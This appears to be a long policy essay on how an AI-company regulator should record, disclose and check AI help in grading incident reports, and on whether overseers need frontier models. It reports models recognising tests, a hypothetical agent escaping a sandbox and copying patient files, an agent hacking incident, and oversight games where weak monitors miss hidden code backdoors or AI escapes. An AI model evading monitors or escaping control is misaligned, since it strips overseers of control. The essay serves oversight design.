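A red-team unit finds only the kinds of problems it tests for. The NRC's mock attackers must keep to an official list of threats, which still did not include attacks from the air when GAO reviewed it in 2006, nearly five years after the September 2001 attacks. Similarly, a unit that tests for leniency toward the vendor may never notice that the model overlooks a new type of incident. Mistakes that turn up in the AI-free sample are a good source of new tests because nobody had to think of them in advance.

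A planted-case score also depends on which cases the unit plants. GAO warns that its results with invented insurance applicants can't be generalised to everyone enrolled. A regulator that plants only blatant violations likewise can't generalise its results to all violations.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars used simple software to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and reduce pollution only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Language models may do the same without being deliberately programmed to. In 2025, researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

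A batch of 280 reports in three nearly identical versions would be easy for a vendor to spot in its logs, and a model that saw several versions together might recognise the pattern. The unit should spread the versions over several weeks, keep them in separate sessions and send them through reviewers' ordinary accounts. Planted cases are harder to recognise because they arrive one at a time among real reports. If the model does well on the unit's tests but reviewers using it still judge the same live reports more mildly than unaided staff do, the regulator should give more weight to the live reports.

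## Disclosing and recording AI assistance in decisions

A regulator can compare AI-assisted grades with unaided ones only if it knows which reports went through the AI, which model read them and what the reviewer did with the answer. Courts, auditors and newspapers need the same information to judge how far the regulator depends on a company it oversees. People use "AI disclosure" for four different ways of providing it:

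- A public list names the AI tools an organisation uses and what it uses them for.
- A notice tells readers of a particular decision that AI helped to produce it.
- A decision record is an internal file on how staff used AI in one case.
- An archive keeps enough material, including the model itself, for an outsider to repeat the analysis.

A public list could show that the hypothetical regulator buys its model from a firm it oversees, but not whether the model was given that firm's reports. Judge McNall's account of using Copilot in the tax case was a good notice because he named the tool and the task and said he had not used it for legal research. The prompts and summaries would belong in a decision record. Testing whether a summary would change if the company had a different name would require an archive, because the same model would have to be run again.

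### A record of one decision

Suppose a company that sells billing software to hospitals reports that its AI agent got out of a test environment and copied 300 patients' files. The agent runs on the model the regulator uses for grading, so the regulator should have sent the report to its second model. But the company left that question on the form blank, and the first model read the report anyway. The decision record might look like this:

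| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case and task | Report 4127: summarise, find similar reports, propose a grade | Separates clerical help from help with the judgement |
| Model and version | Main model, version of 2 March, default settings | Identifies the cases a faulty version affected |
| Vendor, developer and host | One company in all three roles | Identifies who could see the question |
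| Interest in the case | Yes: the agent runs on this developer's model | Reveals missed recusals |
| Prompt | Standard prompt 14, no additions; vendor's standing instructions unknown | Reveals leading questions |
| Sources supplied | The 22-page report and five similar ones, without the attached server logs | Separates what the model missed from what it never received |
| Output | Summary omits the copied files; proposed grade "minor" (full text attached) | Preserves an answer the model may never give again |
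| Reviewer's changes | Grade raised to "serious"; copied files added from page 17 | Measures how far staff depart from the AI |
| Checks and time | Read the whole report; 6.8 hours | Exposes approval without reading |
| Signed by | Reviewer, 14 September; senior colleague, 15 September | Identifies who is accountable |

Software can fill in most of each record. If the reviewer's part takes three minutes per record, 10,000 records take 500 hours a year, or about $21,000 of staff time. At 50,000 tokens per report, the text of a year's reports takes up only about 2 gigabytes. The regulator should store this text on its own computers, not the vendor's.

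US agencies may need records of how they used AI if their decisions are challenged in court. *Don't Believe the Hype*, which Skerry wrote for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an argument that an agency using AI to write rules may have to explain how staff prompted it and checked its responses.

### What the records reveal about dependence

The simplest measure is how often reviewers change the AI's proposed grade. Suppose they change 12% of the proposed grades on the 9,400 reports from other companies but only 6% on the developer's own 600. That is 36 changes instead of the 72 expected at the 12% rate, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

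Reviewers may depart from the AI's grades less often on its developer's reports for several reasons. The developer may write clearer reports, which the model grades more accurately, or reviewers may assume that the model is more reliable on its maker's products. The departure rate can also fail to reveal bias. If the model grades 30 reports too mildly and reviewers accept all 30, the records will contain nothing unusual. If reviewers correct the mild grades, they will depart from the AI more often on the developer's reports. The regulator therefore also needs to check whether reviewers made the grades harsher or milder, and compare the grades with those in the sample graded without AI.

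The records are more useful for identifying reviewers who have stopped checking. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recommends monitoring how often each official overrides the AI and looking for approvals made too fast for anyone to have read the case. If the average reviewer changes 12% of grades, someone who changes none of 250 is almost certainly working differently from everyone else. Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides, though, because staff could easily meet it with pointless changes.

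### Public lists and their gaps

A US law of December 2022 requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about twice as many as in 2024. Agencies rated 445 of them high-impact. They also named suppliers, and Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries and Claude in 25. An up-to-date list like this shows which agencies would be affected if a vendor or the government withdrew a model. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies are exempt, as are other agencies' national security uses.

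Agencies have not always reported their AI use accurately or on time. When GAO checked 20 agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them, and two inventories listed tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration complied with the inventory law years late, although it had used machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021.

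Britain asks for more detail about each tool. Its 2021 Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is now mandatory for central government departments and many of their attached public bodies. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) lists a record for a tool that helps an inspectorate choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold details that would help people game a tool or would harm law enforcement.

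Many British departments at first failed to list their AI, according to Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency*. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that there were 125 published records by April 2026, and that the government had met its target of covering every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. Meeting that target doesn't show whether departments missed any tools.

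Australia has required its agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or uninformative. Open Forum attributes this to the lack of penalties and the lack of a central register.

The EU's AI Act requires several kinds of disclosure for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits and helping judges research and apply the law. Public authorities must register these uses in an EU database, tell people when the AI helps to make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. They probably wouldn't apply to the invented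 regulator in any case, because grading companies' incident reports is not on the high-risk list.

For an oversight body, the most useful addition to any of these lists would be a column stating whether it oversees the vendor or the developer.

### Notices from judges and reviewers

US federal courts have no general duty to tell the parties when a judge uses AI. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), interim guidance sent to all federal courts in July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommends that users "consider whether the use of AI should be disclosed". InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) reports that the guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, when the head of the courts' AI task force expected further work within a year. Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe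 their preparatory work either, so McNall went further than the guidance there requires.

A compulsory disclosure rule does not guarantee honesty. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, and threatened to reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. It used detection software to flag suspicious papers and reviews. Because such software makes mistakes, the organisers acted only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. Someone who hid their use of AI and checked the result carefully would probably have escaped punishment. Pangram, which makes detection software, classed about a fifth of the conference's reviews as written entirely by AI.

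News organisations in the EU have an easier rule to meet. The AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for. Most newspapers could therefore use AI heavily without publishing a notice.

### Two court orders with AI errors

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing errors from AI tools their staff had used. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case that attributed invented quotations to the defendants. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that, according to MeriTalk, named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the case.

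Lawyers noticed the errors within weeks, and both judges withdrew the documents. The judges didn't explain the role of AI until October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them. Neals (2025) said that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public court documents. Both courts had issued early drafts without the usual review.

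A decision record would have helped most in Wingate's court, where the clerk could have logged the tool, the prompt and the documents supplied. Comparing the output with those documents would have shown whether the false names came from Perplexity or from later editing. The record's field for checks would have been empty, and filing software could have blocked publication of an unsigned order. The parties would also have learned from the record within days what they instead waited three months to find out.

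A disclosure form might have done nothing in Neals's court, because an intern who hides the use of ChatGPT won't fill one in. Automatic logging would have caught this only if the intern had used a court computer. Neals has since put the ban on generative AI in writing, but a ban may make staff less willing to admit using it, as with the ICML reviewers who broke theirs. Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached, which should catch invented cases whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

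### Chatbot logs as public records

Logs have already exposed how some officials use AI. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes a Georgia city manager's ChatGPT logs, which the news site Transformer had obtained. The city had passed an ordinance on data centres without a public hearing, and the manager asked the chatbot to reword a text "without sound[ing] like we broke the law". ChatGPT had also written most of the ordinance, and its maker, OpenAI, needs many data centres. Without the logs, nobody could have looked into whether the chatbot slanted the text, though OpenAI's need for data centres doesn't mean that it did.

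*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats both prompts and answers as subject to freedom of information requests when staff use AI for work. If the tool stores old conversations, the public body must search them for requested information. The law's exemptions still apply, but they don't cover inaccuracy.

Thomas Elsbury, whose business deals with tax claims for software, asked the UK tax authority, HMRC, about its use of generative AI on claims for research tax relief. HMRC refused to confirm or deny that it held such information, and the Information Commissioner supported the refusal. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that the tribunal overruled them both and ordered HMRC to say within 35 working days whether it held the information, and then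 to release it or justify withholding it.

US federal rules leave larger gaps. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts and answers probably count if an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. A conversation that stays on ChatGPT's servers may not count. Even when a draft is a record, the agency is allowed to destroy it once it has produced the next version.

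An AI's proposed grade could fall under that last rule. If the regulator deleted each proposal once the reviewer settled the grade, it could not calculate how often its staff depart from the AI. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create such records effectively shield their decisions from oversight. An agency can also choose to keep more, as the U.S. Army (2025) did when it made the owners of its AI systems responsible for capturing the records those systems generate, including prompts and answers.

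### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo proposes that whenever a US agency adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases, it should add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record that courts review. The dossier would cover:

- what the system does, and whether staff actually use their power to overrule it
- the data behind it, and known gaps in that data
- its measured performance, including differences between groups of people
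- attempts to make it fail, and what the agency did about the weaknesses they exposed
- how the agency will notice if performance gets worse
- what anyone can reconstruct about the reasons for a particular output
- every change to the model or its data, with the reason
- who is responsible for the system and can authorise changes
- the vendor's terms, including audit rights and trade secrets.

The dossier for a high-stakes system would need much more detail than the dossier for one that sorts mail. If an update materially changed the results, the factors behind them or the people they affected, the agency would have to revise the dossier and give public notice. For the hypothetical regulator, an update that cut the share of reports graded serious from 10% to 7% would probably count as a material change.

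In return, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier and obtained an independent audit. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. If a vendor claimed that the relevant details were trade secrets, a court could let the challengers' experts see them under a confidentiality order.

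The dossier describes a system and the decision record describes a case, so the two complement each other. An oversight body should add to the dossier a statement of whether it oversees the vendor or developer, which isn't among Caputo's elements. It should also extend the dossier to tools used to choose whom to investigate, because those decisions often come before any rule or case.

Caputo suggests that the White House budget office could centrally review high-impact systems. This would give the president's staff a say over the tools of bodies that may have to investigate the government. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An audit office that reports to the legislature, such as GAO, would be a safer reviewer.

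### Secrecy, trust and boilerplate

Officials and judges need to be able to test bad ideas in private. If every prompt could become public, they might stop asking frank questions or move to personal accounts, where nobody keeps a record. An oversight body can keep records sealed while a case is open, give appeal courts and auditors access when they need it, and publish only totals. Deleting the records is a poor way to protect deliberations if the vendor keeps its own log, because a vendor that the body oversees could then have a better record of the body's thinking than the body does.

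Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, and less still in those whose use was exposed by someone else. HMRC's secrecy didn't preserve trust either. The tribunal gave considerable weight to Elsbury's argument that unexplained letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning were eroding taxpayers' confidence. An oversight body that expects requests for its logs is probably better off disclosing its AI use before they arrive.

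Neals and Wingate both pointed out that their ordinary citation-checking tools contain AI. A rule requiring notice of any AI use would therefore put the same boilerplate on nearly every judgment, and readers would soon ignore it. A better rule would require notice only when AI summarised evidence, proposed a result or drafted reasons. The notice would have to name the task, the developer and the person who checked the work.

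### Models that no longer exist

After a vendor retires a model, the record of what it wrote is still useful, but nobody can rerun the model with a different company name or with the missing server logs included. An oversight body can avoid this problem by running a frozen open-weight model.

With a commercial model, the regulator has to run the tests while the model is still available. For any case that may lead to a penalty, it could run a swap test, with ten readings under each name, and store all the answers. At 75 cents a reading, this costs $15 a case. A court could also later give the stored file to a newer model, but a different answer wouldn't prove that the original answer was wrong.

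### What disclosure can do alone

If the regulator published that its reviewers leave unchanged 94% of the grades the model gives to its own developer's reports, the public would learn a good deal about how much the regulator depends on the model. Disclosure would not change the grades, stop the vendor from reading the regulator's questions, restore access after a cut-off, or keep staff in practice at grading without the model. If the regulator has no other model and too few reviewers who can work unaided, it will send next year's reports to the same model.

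Naming the exact model can weaken oversight, because companies can then test their reports on it before filing them. The regulator should publish the developer's name immediately, since that reveals the conflict of interest, but withhold the model version until it is no longer in use. Companies could still guess the version, but that would take more work.

Records are more useful when they support an enforceable rule. The regulator needs a record of which model read which report to prove that it kept a model away from its developer's reports, or limited any one firm's model to half of its work. A company or an injured patient who learns that a model with a conflict of interest helped to grade an incident can ask for a new review. The regulator then needs a second model, or a reviewer who can grade the incident without one.

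## Whether overseers need AI as capable as the AI they oversee

Many of the designs described so far leave an oversight body with a weaker model than the companies it oversees have. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, public models are further behind, and developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Overseers that need AI as capable as the AI they oversee will have to get it from a firm they oversee, so independence is much easier to achieve if a weaker model is enough.

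### The case for keeping up

A weaker overseer could fall behind in volume, speed and subtlety. Suppose the number of incident reports doubles every year because companies run more AI agents. After three years, the hypothetical regulator's 40 reviewers would receive 80,000 reports a year instead of 10,000, and could spend 54 minutes on each instead of 7.2 hours. Sampling would help only partly. A random sample of 840 reports measures the average error rate about as precisely among 80,000 reports as among 10,000. But if ten of the 80,000 contained signs of a coming disaster, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

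Faster progress also means that any delay leaves an overseer further behind. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). At that pace, a regulator whose model is six months behind is missing as much progress as used to take a year.

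Subtle mistakes are the hardest to deal with, because an overseer may read the evidence and still not recognise them. In an experiment described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A regulator's reviewers could easily pick up the same habits when reading agents' logs.

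### The case that checking is easier than producing

For many tasks, an overseer can check an answer with much less ability than it took to produce it. An auditor can notice that a company's bank balance doesn't match its books without being able to run the company. Many oversight bodies also have legal powers that no model can replace. They can demand documents, question staff, make a company prove its claims and punish it for lying. A regulator that orders a company to hand over its server logs may quickly learn facts that a frontier model could only be used to infer from the incident report.

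Mathematics offers the clearest example of a checker less capable than the AI it checks. In 2026, frontier models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and some of the proofs came as code for Lean, a proof checker. Someone first writes the theorem as a precise statement. The model then supplies a proof in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean's core, a program small enough for experts to inspect, checks the steps one at a time. It can do this even though it could not have found the proof, and a persuasive explanation does not affect the result.

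*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to AI agents. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. A language model judging the whole booking might miss the one-day error. In FormalJudge, the language model helps turn the user's instructions into formal rules and extracts simple facts, such as the two dates and the total cost. A separate program then checks whether the facts satisfy the rules. It accepts the $750 total but rejects the booking because the dates don't match.

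With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion. Zhou and colleagues took the correct answers from a vote among three frontier models, so the experiment shows that a small judge can mostly reproduce frontier models' verdicts. If the small judge had caught a deception that all three missed, its answer would have counted as a mistake.

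### Where checking stops being easy

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, which may not be what they meant. Suppose a hospital's supplier proves that its agent never copied patients' files outside the hospital's network. The proof could be correct even if the agent had shown the files to a stranger. Writing the right requirement means understanding what could go wrong, and a more capable system can go wrong in more ways.

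Other questions can't be stated precisely enough to prove an answer. A program can confirm that a company reported an incident within 72 hours, but not that its response was adequate or its safety tests realistic. People disagree about such things even when they have all the facts.

A check also can't reveal a fact the company has withheld. If a company leaves the server logs out of an incident report, an overseer will learn no more about those logs by using a frontier model to read the report than by using a weak one.

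An overseer may gain more from working out what to look for than from buying a better model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors on a problem that a 20-line program can detect. The models mostly missed it, and more capable ones did no better, although a comparison of nine models would reveal only a large difference. Once told what to compare, the models were right almost every time.

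### What happens when weaker models supervise stronger ones

Researchers call the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisor "scalable oversight". Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied it with four games, each between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

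1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then used scores from a public ranking of chatbots to estimate how skill in each game rises with general capability. From these estimates, they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success with a 400-point gap |
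|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | As a group of five, find the one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These figures already allow for the best use of intermediate models, in which the overseer supervises a slightly stronger model, which then supervises a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 51% of the time. A regulator of AI companies might also get its intermediate models from the firms it oversees.

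The results are discouraging, but a gap of 400 points is large compared with the 92 points between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on expert knowledge work. The two scales differ, but if an overseer were 92 points behind in the game itself, it would be at a real disadvantage but still have a 37% chance of winning under the formula. The games also used older models that were instructed to play a role, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

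The differences between games are probably more useful. In debates, capability helped judges but made almost no difference to the debaters, so a more capable judge could improve oversight. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a flawed program that still worked, not because they hid the flaw better. An oversight body should therefore try to turn its work into tasks that favour the checker.

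Later research has examined when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped the judge when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In two pairings that met neither condition, debate made no difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A regulator could ask a strong model for a single list of objections to a company's safety claim and have its staff check each one.

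People may judge debates better than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had both judge debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People became more accurate, especially those who had been unsure. The models' results were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

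A small model may be enough for routine supervision. *ReplayRCA* (2026) had five models watch agents at work and intervene when something seemed to be going wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored a net improvement of 27.5 points, statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 29.1. But all the failed runs came from three of the weaker agents, so the result doesn't show that a small model could supervise a frontier agent.

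### Power to overrule only with proof

A reviewer can make things worse by overruling decisions that were already right. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested whether limiting a reviewer's authority would prevent this. One agent chose among seven options, which had to respect a fixed limit and then, among those that did, give the best overall result. A second model reviewed the choice under two rules:

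- Broad power: the reviewer's recommendation always took effect.
- Evidence gate: the recommendation took effect only if the reviewer showed that the choice broke the limit and that the replacement didn't. A simple program checked this evidence against the data.

In the first set of tasks, which concerned policy choices, each of the two reviewing models reviewed 96 correct decisions. When given broad power, each replaced 85 of them with worse ones. The evidence gate prevented all of these mistakes without reducing the number of violations that the reviewers repaired with the best option.

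In a second set of tasks, which involved choosing public projects, the gate blocked some improvements. When the original choice was within the limit but not the best available, reviewers with broad power often found the best one, but the gate prevented them from imposing it. For one model, Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of best choices by 51 percentage points. When the original choice was already the best, the gate raised that share by 59.4 points. For choices within the limit, the gate therefore improved Qwen's overall results if more than 51/(51 + 59.4), or 46%, of them were already the best. For the other model, Mistral Small, the threshold was 68%.

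Telling the reviewers that they could leave a decision alone was an unreliable substitute. In a further test with that option, Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions but repaired only 27 of 48 violations. Mistral repaired 47 of the 48 violations but also replaced every correct decision. Both are small models, and the tasks had known answers, so the numbers won't carry over to a regulator, but the mechanism probably will because it depends on who is allowed to change what.

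A regulator with a modest model could give it a similarly narrow power. For example, the model could raise a reviewer's grade by itself only if it quoted a passage from the report that a written rule treats as decisive, such as one stating that an agent copied patients' files. A simple program would confirm that the passage was in the report, and a senior colleague would sample these changes to catch quotations taken out of context. On everything else, the model would only advise. This suits an overseer whose AI is less capable than the AI it oversees, because proving one violation takes less ability than finding the best decision. But as Ali points out, if the rule leaves something out, the check will consistently protect the wrong outcome.

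The same reasoning applies to the regulator's powers over companies. The regulator could order an immediate stop when a company's records show that it has crossed a fixed limit, and use a slower procedure, with a hearing, when the case depends on judgement.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, so the public saw little of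 the reasoning behind the conclusion.

METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, which is better than an undisclosed redaction, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure how to combine it. A second team might have interpreted it differently. Giving outside readers a frontier model would not have helped them, because they did not have the redacted evidence for it to analyze.

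METR's access also had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them.

A careful reader with both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report could find a useful difference between them without a more powerful model. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found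 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of METR's objections were that a staff survey had a small sample and that its questions were too coarse. A good statistician could have raised these objections without AI.

METR had no legal power to see any of this material. A regulator with the right to inspect could read all of it and keep trade secrets confidential, and a court could settle disputes about what to publish. In that sense, legal power can replace capability, but only where a legislature has granted it.

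### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because models can cause harm while a company uses them internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and stands to gain from more of it, but that doesn't weaken its point about timing.

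In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on equipment it supplies, and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

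OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers a single large training run.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it can publish. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain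 how it limits the conclusions. An engineer could therefore tell Apollo about a serious problem, and the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified statement.

Both arrangements give outsiders far more information. But working inside a company could create the same exposure for an oversight body as using the company's model. If evaluators write their notes on the company's computers, the company could in principle see which leads they are following. A regulator's inspectors may read sensitive files on the company's machines if necessary, but they should keep their notes and drafts on their own machines.

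### Which tasks need a frontier model

| Task | AI needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a new model can do | Frontier | The tester needs the model itself, since no weaker one has the same abilities |
| Finding hidden flaws in code from frontier agents | Frontier | Weak overseers did badly at this even in simple games |
| Assessing a new technical argument that has no checkable proof | Frontier | The mistake may be too subtle for a weaker model or for most staff |
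| Summarising incident reports and proposing grades | Some months behind | The reports are ordinary prose, and staff can measure the model's accuracy on settled cases |
| Watching agents do routine work | Some months behind | A small open-weight model tied for the best result in *ReplayRCA* |
| Extracting dates, amounts and actions from files | Some months behind | Each question is simple, and a program can then apply the rules |
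| Checking sums, deadlines, missing attachments and formal proofs | None | Ordinary software does this and gives the same answer every time |
| Comparing a firm's public statements with its private documents | None | A careful reader can do it, and access is the difficult part |
| Interviewing staff and inspecting premises | None | These depend on legal authority and on people's willingness to talk |
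| Deciding how much risk is acceptable, or how large a fine should be | None | These are value judgements for which an official has to answer |

Some tasks fall under several rows of the table. An investigation into an agent's escape might start with a frontier model searching the agent's code, continue with a weaker model sorting the logs, and end with an official deciding on a penalty. A model could also speed up the comparison of public and private documents if there were thousands of pages.

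Tasks can move up the table as companies' AI improves. For example, incident reports may become harder to assess if frontier agents write them about other frontier agents. The invented regulator could test for this once a year by running a frontier model and its usual model on the same 650 settled reports, at about $500 per model. If the frontier model caught many more violations, the regulator would know its usual model was no longer good enough for that task.

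Even then, the regulator would need frontier access for only part of its work. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 reports needed a deep technical investigation, and each investigation used 100 times as much computing as an ordinary report. At $75 each, the investigations would cost $15,000 a year.

### Guaranteed access, checkable evidence and slower deployment

For those 200 reports, the law could require developers to supply the regulator with their best models at a fixed price, with no right to refuse a request or read the regulator's questions. The regulator should get access to an unreleased model when most of the developer's staff do. Otherwise the developer could use the model for months to help build its successor before the regulator saw it. The regulator would still not use a model in cases about its developer, except when testing that model.

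Developers would have good reason to worry about security, since a regulator with 40 reviewers is easier to steal from than a large AI company. A secure government facility that several regulators share would be a reasonable compromise, provided neither the developer nor a ministry could read the logs.

Companies could also have a duty to make their claims easy to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A law based on this idea could require a company to supply, for each claim, the original logs, the code for rerunning its tests and a list of failed tests. If the company couldn't support a claim, the regulator would treat it as false. The regulator would receive everything, and only the public version could be redacted.

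This would move much of the work to the company, which has the more capable AI. Companies could also correct errors before filing. In the FormalJudge experiments, agents that received feedback from the formal checks improved from 70.7% to 99.8% accuracy in three rounds. If companies chose which claims to prove, they could pick easy ones and leave out the ones that matter, so the regulator has to write the list itself.

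Sometimes checking will still take longer than building. If a company releases a new version every 30 days and a proper check takes 45, the regulator will finish checking only eight of the 12 versions released in a year. The regulator could hire more people, or the company could wait. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A law could let companies release new versions freely for ordinary uses, but make them wait for the check before using one where mistakes would be hard to reverse, such as in hospitals or in training the next model.

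Waiting has drawbacks, especially if a new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, so the rule would need an exception for urgent repairs. It would also need a deadline for the regulator, which can be slow because it is understaffed or too cautious. If the regulator missed it, a court or an independent panel could decide whether the company had to keep waiting. Automatic approval would be worse, because it would give companies a reason to overload the regulator with new versions.
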